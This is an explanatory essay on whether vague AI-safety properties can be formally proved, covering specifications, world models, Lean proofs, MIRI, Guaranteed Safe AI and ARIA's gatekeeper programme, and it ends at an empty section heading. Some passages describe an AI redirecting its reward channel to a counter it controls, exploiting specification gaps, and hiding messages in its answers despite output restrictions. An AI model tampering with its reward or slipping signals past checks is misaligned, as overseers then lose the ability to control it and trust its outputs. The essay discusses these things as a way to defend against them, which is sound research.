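# Can vague properties be rigorously proved? The case for and against formalising correctness in AGI research

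## What proving a vague property could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people do. Researchers who work on its safety describe the systems they want in informal terms such as "safe", "aligned" (pursuing the goals that people meant it to pursue) and "corrigible" (accepting correction or shutdown without resistance). Engineers can prove some properties of computer programs mathematically instead of only testing for them. For more than twenty years, AI researchers have disagreed about whether a property like safety could ever be proved, and whether trying to prove it keeps their field practical or turns it into an argument about words.

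People want a proof partly because AI might rewrite its own code, and such a system could pass through many versions that nobody has tested. In *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005), Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), proposed treating "Friendliness", his term for an AI's lasting benevolence, as an invariant, meaning a condition that one can prove the system will obey through every round of self-improvement. The blog essay *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* sees no hope of formally proving a superintelligent system friendly "everywhere and always", and argues that such a system will probably emerge by surprise from someone's experiments.

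### Vague words

A word is vague if it has borderline cases, things to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man 1.8 metres tall, who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and measuring him more carefully will not help. In 1902, the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce attributed this kind of uncertainty to speakers' unsettled habits of language, not to ignorance. People agree that a car is a vehicle, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science they disagree about elevators, and the same person may answer differently on different occasions.

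Borderline cases lead to an old puzzle, the sorites paradox. A person ten feet tall is tall, and anyone whose height is within a thousandth of an inch of a tall person's is surely tall too. But after 119,000 such steps, we have to conclude that a person one inch high is tall. This version comes from the economist Barton Lipman, whose *Why is Language Vague?* (2025) lists "bald", "red", "many" and "probably" among the other words that cause the same problem.

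Vagueness differs from ambiguity, which means having several meanings. "Child" can mean someone's offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which she intends. If she tries to remove the vagueness by announcing that "child" means anyone under eighteen, she instead introduces a new, sharper term for a special purpose. Some researchers classify vagueness as a kind of ambiguity, on the view that one vague expression corresponds to many possible meanings, but this practical difference remains. Vagueness also differs from a lack of detail. Lipman notes that "above six feet" gives a listener less information than "six foot two", yet both are precise.

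Terms in AI safety can be ambiguous or vague. One engineer may call a system safe because it will not harm its users, and another because outsiders cannot break into it, but they can clear up the confusion in one sentence. The vagueness of "manipulative" is harder to resolve. An assistant that urges a user to see a doctor might cite a statistic, then a frightening statistic, then a frightening story chosen to suit that user's fears, and ordinary usage does not settle where in the series manipulation begins.

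### Specifications, world models and proofs

A formal specification states in mathematical language what a system must do or must never do. Computer scientists call a system correct when it meets its formal specification. Correctness is therefore always relative to a specification, and without one there is nothing to prove. For AI-generated software, this reverses the usual order of work, because someone has to write down completely what the system should do before anyone can prove it correct. *The Specification Spectrum* discusses this problem under the name "specification inversion".

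A separate question is whether the specification is adequate, meaning that the formal definition matches the informal idea behind it. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made nearly the same distinction in 1989, in a passage that Jackson quotes and then disputes in *Engineering and Software Engineering*. Dijkstra separated the "correctness problem" of how to design an engine that meets the specification from the "pleasantness problem" of whether such an engine is the one people would like to have. He assigned the first to symbol manipulation and the second to psychology and experiment.

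A proof about behaviour also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the system's environment. Someone who proves that a pendulum clock keeps time assumes a certain strength of gravity and a clock that stands upright and still. A ship at sea rocks the clock, so the proof no longer applies.

Given a specification and a world model, one can ask for a proof. Tests check particular inputs, but a proof covers every input the specification covers, including those nobody thought to try. Goertzel (2005), in *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, pointed to a programming framework that allowed claims about a program to be supported by someone's word, tests or formal proofs.

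Long proofs are easy to get wrong, so researchers increasingly write them for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the best known. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay on the website of Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains why these checks can be trusted. A small program called the kernel, a few thousand lines long, checks the proof. People or AI systems may find the proof by any method, because the kernel will reject it if it contains a mistake. Several independently written kernels can check one another.

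### A sorting program

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a program sorts lists of numbers. She writes f(xs) for the output of the program on the list xs, and she begins with this specification:

For every list xs, f(xs) is in ascending order.

A list is in ascending order if no number in it is larger than one that comes after it. Suppose a program ignores its input and always returns the empty list. Its output is always in ascending order, because an empty list has no two numbers that could be in the wrong order. This is a complete proof that Lean would accept, even though the program is useless.

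The engineer did not make a mistake in her reasoning. She left out something so obvious that she had not noticed she was assuming it, namely that the output should contain the same numbers as the input. So she adds a condition:

For every list xs, f(xs) is in ascending order, and f(xs) is a rearrangement of xs.

A rearrangement contains the same elements, each the same number of times. The empty list is not a rearrangement of [3, 1, 2], so the useless program now fails. The amended specification also excludes a program from the lecture slides *Another classic mis-specification*, which overwrites a list of n numbers with the numbers 1 to n. Its output is in ascending order and has the right length. The engineer still needs the ordering condition, because a program that returns its input unchanged always produces a rearrangement.

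The course notes *Specifications in Practice* state this specification in Lean and prove that insertion sort meets it. Insertion sort sets aside the first number in a list, sorts the rest, and inserts that number just before the first one that is at least as large. Given [5, 3, 1, 4, 2], it returns [1, 2, 3, 4, 5].

Most of the proof concerns inserting one new number, x, into a sorted list made up of a first number h followed by a tail t. Because the list is sorted, h is no larger than anything in t. If x is no larger than h, x goes in front, and it is no larger than anything behind it. If x is larger than h, h stays in front and x is inserted into t. Everything behind h is then either x or a member of t, so h is no larger than any of it. The list stays in order in both cases, provided that inserting x into t keeps t in order, which follows from the same argument applied to a shorter list.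 Insertion also adds x and removes nothing, so the result is a rearrangement of the old list with x included. The empty list is already sorted and each insertion preserves both conditions, so by induction the program sorts lists of every length.

The English text of the same notes mistakenly describes a program that returns the empty list as one that would satisfy the rearrangement condition alone, which is false for any non-empty input. Lean could not catch this error because it checks only the formal code.

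Even here, some questions about adequacy remain. *What is a sorting function* begins from a standard textbook definition, much like the engineer's, and asks whether one can sort only numbers, or also strings, sets and trees. People often want to sort records by a key, such as customers by surname. Under the definition in the teaching text *Specifications for a sorting program*, two records with the same key may come out in either order, but a user might expect two customers named Smith to stay in their original order. Computer scientists call sorting that preserves this order "stable", and specifying it takes a further condition. The issue does not arise for plain numbers, because nobody can tell one 3 from another, and the two-part definition seems to capture everything that anyone means by sorting them.

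### Where such a proof can fail

A proof about a real-world system can fail because the definition doesn't capture the informal idea, the world model doesn't match the world, or the proof itself contains an error.

In the empty-list example, the definition fails to capture the idea behind it. Yudkowsky gave a similar example for advanced AI, based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical design for an agent that maximises a reward signal. In his example, a self-improving relative of AIXI provably keeps the goal "maximise the reward channel". Its designers take the reward channel to be a green button that they press when they are pleased. The AI might alter the channel to refer to an internal counter that it can increase at will, and the counter would still fit the formal definition of "reward channel". The theorem would hold, but the designers "would have proved something unhelpful".

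Pure mathematics has disputes of this kind too. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI produced a proof, checked in Lean, that pure Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory is part of the mathematics of particle physics, and "exists" means roughly that its equations define something consistent. The blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* objects that the official statement of the prize problem excludes the weak sense of existence that OpenAI proved. Rechecking the proof in Lean cannot settle this, because the disagreement is about what the problem's authors meant.

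The gap between world model and world can be just as small and easy to miss. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle element, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. The computer scientist Jon Bentley published a version with a proof that it was correct. About two decades later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program contained a bug, and that his own version in Java's standard library had the same one. Both programs found the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions and halving the sum. This always works with mathematical integers, but a standard Java integer cannot exceed 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. Lists of around a billion elements therefore made the program crash. Bentley's proof was sound for the numbers he had assumed, and programmers in the 1980s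 did not expect lists of that size.

Software that acts on physical things depends on a much larger world model. Jackson argues that we must judge a radiotherapy machine's program by whether patients receive the prescribed dose at the prescribed spot, which depends on the machinery, the staff and how the patient lies. He rejects Dijkstra's idea that a specification can be a "firewall" between the program and these factors, because the program and its surroundings affect each other at every step. If he is right about radiotherapy, the difficulty is greater for an AGI, whose surroundings would include people it talks to and influences.

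Errors inside the proof are the most familiar kind. A commenter in the online discussion *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* observed that cryptographers, after decades of trying to prove their schemes secure, still published faulty proofs, as well as sound proofs about faulty definitions of "security". The commenter expected proofs about AGI to be harder still. Machine checking reduces the risk of error but does not quite remove it. The essay on de Moura's site reports that researchers who verified Rabia, a method by which a network of computers reaches agreement, found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification. The inconsistency had gone unnoticed across two separate tools. This kind of error is serious because contradictory assumptions can be used to prove anything.

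A proof assistant also checks only the proof it receives, which may not be the one on paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When asked to put this proof into Lean, the chatbot found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Anyone who took the Lean check as applying to the written proof would have wrongly concluded that the written proof was valid.

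Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One step in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker result. Another step has a different bound and argument in the Lean version. These mismatches don't undermine the theorem itself. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does represent a solution, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models may have found two distinct proofs. But the Lean check doesn't establish that every step in the paper is right.

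### Two readings of the question

Strictly speaking, nobody can prove a vague property. Proofs need precise terms, and Mahtani (2018) notes in *Vagueness* that such terms belong to the languages of logic and mathematics. The sorites paradox shows what would go wrong without them. Suppose a mathematician used "tall" in a proof, along with the everyday rule that a thousandth of an inch never makes the difference between being tall and not. She could then prove by induction, the method that proved insertion sort correct, that a person one inch high is tall. To avoid this, she must give up the rule and choose a cutoff for "tall", and her proofs would then be about that cutoff.

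That answer is right, but it would rule out too much. Legislators replaced "child" with an age limit for certain purposes, and courts apply the limit every day without supposing that people change overnight on a birthday. Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. It is more useful to ask whether some precise definition of a vague property can be good enough for a proof about it to matter. Borderline cases can't count against such a definition, since ordinary usage gives no right answer there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists other standards: simplicity, fruitfulness, and conservativeness, which means classifying most of the clear cases as before.

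A definition can be useful without settling the borderline cases. We can agree that a man over seven feet is tall without knowing where tallness begins, so a proof that his height exceeds seven feet shows that he is tall in the ordinary sense. Likewise, if a condition were so strict that only clearly safe systems could meet it, proving that a system met it would show that the system was safe, even though "safe" is vague. But such a condition may exclude nearly every system worth building, and a machine that does nothing may meet it most easily. Somebody must also judge, without a proof, that everything the condition admits is safe.

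Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check its own invariant against what its programmers had intended. He wanted near certainty about the transistors but accepted "say, 90% probability" about the intention. He added that he was still trying to work out how to do this check.

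## The case for making correctness formal

Advocates of proof give several reasons for it, and someone can accept one without the rest. Proofs may stay reliable through a long series of changes to a system. Trying to write a definition shows whether anyone understands the problem. Other people can criticise a precise claim. Some precise questions are also simple enough to work on before AGI exists.

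### Reliability over many steps

Yudkowsky made the argument about long series in a September 2005 mailing-list message, which MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* quotes. He argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. He did not claim that proofs are certain, since no one can rule out that the axioms contradict one another.

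Suppose instead that an AI relies on tests or good judgement, and each rewrite of its code has a 99.9% chance of keeping its goals intact. If failures are independent, the chance that n rewrites all succeed is 0.999ⁿ.

| Rewrites | Chance that all succeed, at 99.9% each | Reliability each one needs for 99% overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 99.999% |
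| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99.9999% |

Tests can hardly meet the standards in the right-hand column. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one rewrite in 100,000 goes wrong, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the rewrites that a more capable successor will make.

Now suppose the AI accepts a rewrite only with a proof that the new version keeps the invariant. If the first version satisfies the invariant, by induction the thousandth does too. An AI that relies on its successor's proofs runs into Löb's theorem, however, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Yudkowsky also knew such proofs would be hard to find. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct unaided in the age of the universe, but that engineers had managed it by choosing the intermediate results themselves and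 letting a machine check the proof. He hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could do the same for its own rewrites.

The 37% figure depends on the failures being independent. If a few flaws cause all of them, an AI that survives its first hundred rewrites will probably survive the rest, and the true figure is higher. Defenders of proof can answer that the AI changes with each rewrite, so its early record is weak evidence about later versions. They can add that a version which has lost its original goal has no reason to restore it.

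With proofs, the risk is shared across rewrites instead of accumulating, because every proof relies on the same axioms, checker and specification. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the axioms or the checker are flawed and a 10% chance, the figure Yudkowsky was willing to accept, that the specification misses what the programmers intended. If these risks are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.99 × 0.9, or about 89%, whether there are ten rewrites or ten thousand. That is far better than 37%, but nearly all the remaining risk is that the specification is inadequate, which the proofs do nothing to reduce.

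A proof about behaviour in the world stops errors of reasoning from compounding, but errors in the world model still compound. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) consider a system proved safe for n steps, using a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε per step. We should then believe that the system will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is again about 37%. To limit the damage, Dalrymple and colleagues would run the system for a fixed period, watch for observations that contradict the model, and switch to a trusted backup if any appear, which helps with errors that show up before they do harm.

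### Understanding the problem

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. He correctly argued that a person was hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could ever play chess, because a chess move, unlike a step in a calculation, doesn't follow necessarily from the one before.

Claude Shannon explained in 1950 how a machine could play chess perfectly. From the current position, it would list every legal move, then every reply, and so on until every line of play had ended. The rules for draws keep this tree finite. The machine would then work backwards from the endings. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. All other positions are draws. The machine would pick the move with the best result.

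No computer could search the whole tree, and the computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 1997, using shortcuts such as skipping branches that cannot affect the choice of move. But programmers knew from Shannon's procedure what their shortcuts were supposed to approximate. Poe could not have started writing a chess program, because he had no idea what it should compute. Working out how a program would behave with unlimited computing power is called unbounded analysis. MIRI used it as a test of understanding, because someone who cannot say how to write a program for a computer the size of Jupiter probably isn't ready to write one for a real computer.

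Deep learning is an awkward case for this view. Engineers have built systems that hold conversations and write software without anyone first describing, even in principle, what a good conversation is. MIRI conceded that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without probability theory, but replied that trial and error can produce a capable system without giving anyone enough confidence that it is safe. It cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design oscillating circuits. One circuit used its tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the board's capacitors. Extensive tests on a simulated board would have missed this possibility if the simulation left out radio.

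A proof about the same simulated board would have missed it too, so the experiment is better evidence for understanding than for proof. An engineer who asked how the real circuit worked would have found nothing on the board that could produce the oscillation, and realised that her picture was incomplete. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and they credit deeper theory with bringing the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Better materials and inspection presumably also helped.

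### Claims that other people can attack

Someone who calls a system safe can always say later that she meant something else. If she instead claims that the program never sends data to an address outside a given list, one counterexample refutes her. A critic might also point out that the program could leak a secret through the timing of its permitted messages. This would show that her claim, though true, was too narrow, and she could then improve it.

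Formal claims also make assumptions explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in. Anyone who concludes from this that the car will fail less than once in a million miles is assuming that other motorists will not drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. In a proof, the behaviour of other motorists has to appear in the world model, where a regulator can dispute it. Cryptographers already state their assumptions this way. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could break his encryption system could also factor large numbers, so everybody knew which assumption to examine. Ron Rivest soon found a kind of attack that the proof did not cover.

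Dalrymple and colleagues expect this openness to help democratic oversight and agreements between parties that do not trust each other, since each party could check the same proof against the same specification. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which depend on each side being able to verify what the other is doing. But only people who can read a specification can criticise it. Few members of the public know probabilistic temporal logic, so most would rely on someone else's translation.

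Notation can also hide a gap. A paper on chess could define the best move as the one with the highest "ideal goodness", write this as G(m), and never explain how to find G. It would look rigorous without showing how to choose a move. A paper on AI safety could do the same with a function for harm. Trying to write the program, or at least an outline of one that a computer with unlimited power could run, reveals the gap, because the author will get stuck at G without a way to compute it.

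### Problems that stay hard when simplified

Researchers who try to define "safe" for all AI systems at once may never get started. MIRI therefore chose its problems by asking what it still could not solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". It kept the problems that mathematicians could make progress on now, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to address, and that people could not safely leave to a machine without solving them first.

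Its standard example was a Jupiter-sized computer with the goal of making as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. Researchers already knew how to solve a similar-looking problem by brute force. If a score comes out of an indestructible box, the computer can treat every program up to a certain length as a hypothesis about the box. It discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions that the remaining programs predict will score highest. It never needs to know what goes on inside any of them. (If the box is destructible, the best plan is probably to break it open and fix the score.)

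This method fails for diamonds because the computer receives no score from outside. It has to count the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and nobody knew how to build a model that it could inspect in this way. Its goal also has to keep referring to the same material when the model changes, for example when the computer learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. "Diamond" can be defined exactly and has hardly any borderline cases, so the difficulty lies in connecting the word to something inside the machine, not in vagueness.

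A simplified problem may leave out whatever made the original hard. Suppose a researcher wants to know how an AI could safely approve a successor, and assumes that the AI can simulate the successor exactly. This makes the problem easy, but an AI can only simulate something smaller than itself, so the solution is useless for an AI that wants to improve. The researcher can fix this by requiring the AI to judge its successor without predicting every action. The problem is then hard again, but she has stated more exactly why.

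MIRI also appealed to history. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church worked out a theory of computation before electronic computers existed, and Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. These cases show that such work can succeed, but not how often it does, because MIRI's list includes no failures.

### What "provably Friendly" meant

Luke Muehlhauser, then director of MIRI, wrote in 2013 that proofs raise confidence but guarantee nothing, because the specification may be inadequate or the proof may contain a mistake. He thought "friendliness" would be much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy and people are bad at philosophy.

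Critics often accused Yudkowsky of promising "provably Friendly" AI. Muehlhauser could not find him using that phrase, though a reader later sent in similar ones from 2008, including "provably correct Friendly AI". According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would give people more reason to trust it, rather than proofs about what it would do in the physical world. MIRI also did not expect to verify an entire AGI. Perhaps only the top layer of control would be simple enough to verify.

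This answers the complaint that nobody can prove a machine will be kind. It also means that people have to argue informally from the AI's structure to its behaviour. Muehlhauser summed up MIRI's message as "If we prove it correct, it might work", adding that without a proof it definitely wouldn't. He gave good reasons to think that proofs help, but hardly any to think that an unproved system must fail. The best support for the claim that it must fail is that risk accumulates over repeated rewrites, but this applies only to an AI that rewrites itself many times with some independent risk each time.

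### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, aim for a guarantee about an AI's effects in the world, which Muehlhauser said Yudkowsky had not meant. They use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of proposals with three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. The AI can remain a black box if the verifier checks its outputs before they take effect.

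A "guarantee" in this sense can be weaker than a proof that nothing will go wrong. It may be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes accurate as the verifier gets more computing power. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Component | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
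| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification | 0: none | 4: a logical formula that relies on neural networks to recognise some human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
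| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 5: automated attacks that make use of the system's internal states | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof that people can read |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" calls a guarantee strong if the verifier reaches at least level 8, where it can calculate, after a finite time, how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. A full formal proof puts that bound at zero, relative to the world model.

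Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that "harm" is vague. They also warn that an easily measured substitute may track harm well in ordinary situations but stop doing so once a capable AI optimises for it (Goodhart's law). One way to avoid this is to set a condition so strict that only safe systems meet it, such as requiring that the AI have no incentive to influence the outside world. Another is to specify the whole system when its parts are hard to define. Nobody can formally define what it takes to recognise a pedestrian in a photograph, but engineers can define a collision. That works for cars because the harm is physical and easy to describe. Bad advice from a chatbot has no obvious equivalent, and whether the advice causes harm may depend on almost anything in the user's life.

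The world model has to include people, and the authors doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and easy to understand. They suggest letting the model allow a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the system to be safe under all of them. A wider set makes the guarantee more believable, but fewer systems can meet it. For example, no moving car could meet it if the set included pedestrians who leap in front of moving cars.

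One objection is that the world may be too complicated to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to take over would need to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate models must be possible too. But a dangerous AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it chooses, and its model can be unreadable, whereas a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, using a model that people can trust. Their stronger reply is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down.

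### The claim that proof is the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) went further in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that proof is the only path to controllable AGI. In their plan, powerful AI would run as proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification, and the hardware would run nothing else. If terrorists wanted to release an engineered virus, the design software would not produce it without a proof that it was safe for humans, the laboratory's DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not take off to spread it.

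The AI could write both the program and the proof, but people would control the specification and would not let the AI write the checker. This division of labour is the most attractive part of the plan, because even a hostile AI cannot get a false theorem past a sound checker. Checkers can also be very small; one for the formal language Metamath takes 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to become good at finding proofs, and the Lean-checked proofs that OpenAI produced in 2026 have confirmed this. They also expected AI to extract what large neural networks had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, because they thought the networks too messy to verify directly.

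Tegmark and Omohundro base their argument that there is no alternative to proof on Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since computers have only finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI may well find that way.

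This argument is correct for an isolated computer that the axioms describe completely. In principle, one could list every state the computer can reach, and if none is unsafe, the list amounts to a proof. But a computer with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, and a single gigabyte is about eight billion bits. A proof might exist but be far too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one does not reveal a flaw. The argument is weaker still for the world outside the computer, which our axioms describe only in part. If no proof exists there, the property fails in some world that fits the axioms, but not necessarily in ours.

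Tegmark and Omohundro accept that a system could be safe without anyone having proved it safe. They argue that people would then be relying on evidence, which a clever adversary can manufacture. This is a good reason to want a proof wherever one is available, but it does not show that every other method must fail.

They put off requirements such as "don't drive humanity extinct" and began with easier ones, such as preventing anyone from getting into a computer without valid credentials, which they called "quite easy" to specify. But the owner wants to keep out people who lack permission, and a thief with a stolen password has valid credentials.

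### ARIA's programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is a £59 million programme backed by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. It was based on Dalrymple's (2023) proposal in *Mathematics for Safe AI* to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", which ARIA (2025) described as AI designed to find and reduce the risks of other AI agents, using a formal world model and safety specifications. The hope was that demonstrating gatekeepers on real problems, such as balancing an electricity grid, would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through them.

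ARIA has since changed the plan. In November 2025 it dropped an £18 million competition to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper and put the money into software tools for writing and checking formal models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, and that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026 the programme's new director, Ammann, added in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme into a broader funding area called Trust Everything, Everywhere, without affecting any active funding.

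ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is also inviting proposals for software with machine-checked proofs of its security properties. Applicants must state which attacks they assume, and a separate team will then try to break what they build. The programme also lists 22 theoretical projects, 15 of them still active, on subjects such as the mathematics of uncertainty and languages for specifications. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

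ARIA attributed the change to the speed of AI progress and the state of international politics, and neither is evidence that the original plan was impossible. Still, engineers can write specifications for the new targets. In 2025 Dalrymple's favourite candidate was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems, and it is much easier to specify what a firewall should block than what counts as harming someone.

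Dalrymple also expects proof checkers to be harder for an AI to cheat than tests. But an AI could still look for gaps in the specification, like the one that let an empty list count as sorted. Ammann notes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust in the results depends increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have to examine carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that would show reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions. Ammann leaves open how much of the work AI can take on, because that depends partly on how aligned and reliable the AI is.

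## The objection that such proofs turn into word games

Reviewers can examine a specification only after someone has written one, and critics doubt that anyone can write one for the properties that matter most. When they call proofs about AI safety word games, they may mean different things. Some think nobody can define the property. Others accept the definition but complain that readers confuse it with the word's ordinary meaning. Some would rather have test results than theorems, and some say a proof only moves the difficulty into the model it assumes. A good reply to one of these complaints often doesn't answer the others.

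### Properties that nobody can define

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, gave three reasons to doubt that anyone would ever prove an AI Friendly. Mathematicians would probably need big advances in several fields. They would also need a formal definition of Friendliness, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. If the proof depended on the AI's surroundings, someone would have to formalise those too, and physicists still lack a complete and consistent theory of physics.

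The gaps in physics matter least, since they concern conditions such as the inside of a black hole, which nobody needs to describe to model a power station. The difficulty with the goal is more serious, as Goertzel and Pitt's own example shows. Bob Jones often wants to kill all Martians, but he aspires to be non-violent. Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should follow people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly the values they would share at their best, so Bob's aspiration would cancel his desire. Goertzel had proposed "coherent aggregated volition", a compact and consistent set of values close to the ones people actually hold. This also leaves out killing Martians, but only because few people want it. If most people were like Bob, the two definitions might disagree, and we could not use a proof about either one to choose between them.

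In 2006 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, sketched a proof that nobody could prove an AI Friendly, but according to *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* the sketch turned out not to be solid. He did publish a related theorem in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006). It concerns programs that can learn to predict every computable sequence up to a given complexity, where the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proved that such a predictor must itself be roughly as complex as the sequences.

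He then proved that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, mathematicians cannot prove that any particular program has this predictive power. If they could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one showing that some program was a powerful predictor, and then run that program. The short program would be both simple and powerful, which contradicts the first result.

Legg concluded that incompleteness limits how well mathematics can analyse intelligent systems in general. But his theorem concerns proofs that a system is powerful, and safety researchers can assume that it is. Suppose an AI controls two valves, and a simple circuit closes each valve whenever the other is open. An engineer can prove that the valves are never open together, however clever the AI is. A commenter on the futility essay made the general point that one can prove "if this AI is powerful, it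 is safe" without proving that it is powerful.

Few of the properties people care about are as simple as the state of two valves. In *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010), Goertzel avoided defining Friendliness by asking for a "steadfast" AI, which keeps its initial goals even as it becomes too intelligent for its creators to understand. One can state this property without saying which goals are good, but a steadfast AI could just as well be devoted to making paperclips.

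Manipulation is harder to leave undefined, because an AI that gives advice is supposed to influence people. The subject came up in October 2013, when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three friendly critics: Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student in machine learning; and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is a transcript of the meeting. Yudkowsky thought "manipulation" was an unnatural category that an AI would not pick up merely by learning to predict the world.

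Amodei suggested asking instead whether the AI's plans take into account how the person will respond to what it says. This test is precise enough to criticise. It would count a teacher as manipulative if she plans a lesson around the questions her pupils will ask, but not a chatbot that flatters people because its training reinforced flattery, without predicting its effect. Steinhardt preferred to list the things the AI is allowed to do, and to keep the list so short that it excludes anything resembling manipulation.

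Nora Ammann, now the director of ARIA's programme, described an extreme version of this idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). The AI receives a formally stated problem and must return a solution, along with proofs that it is correct and that no other solution is. The AI then can't hide a message in its choice of solution. It can only answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Over twenty problems it could still choose among 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of answering and declining, so a commenter suggested limiting the number of uses. Nobody knows what limit would be safe. The method also doesn't work for tasks with more than one acceptable answer, such as writing a letter.

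Ammann conceded that Guaranteed Safe AI is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Dickson (2024) explained part of the problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, so a definition of misinformation would have to cover what readers later do with an answer, which the chatbot's designers cannot know.

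For electricity grids and supply chains, Ammann would specify a set of forbidden states and require the AI to reach its target without entering them. Manipulation is harder to specify this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which includes guaranteed safety among its priorities, points out that a physicist who discovers an algorithm for steering a rocket can usually write it down, but can't write down the algorithm by which she recognises her mother. A grid operator can usually write down which voltages are dangerous, but most people's knowledge of when they are being manipulated is more like recognising a face.

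### Names that promise more than the definitions

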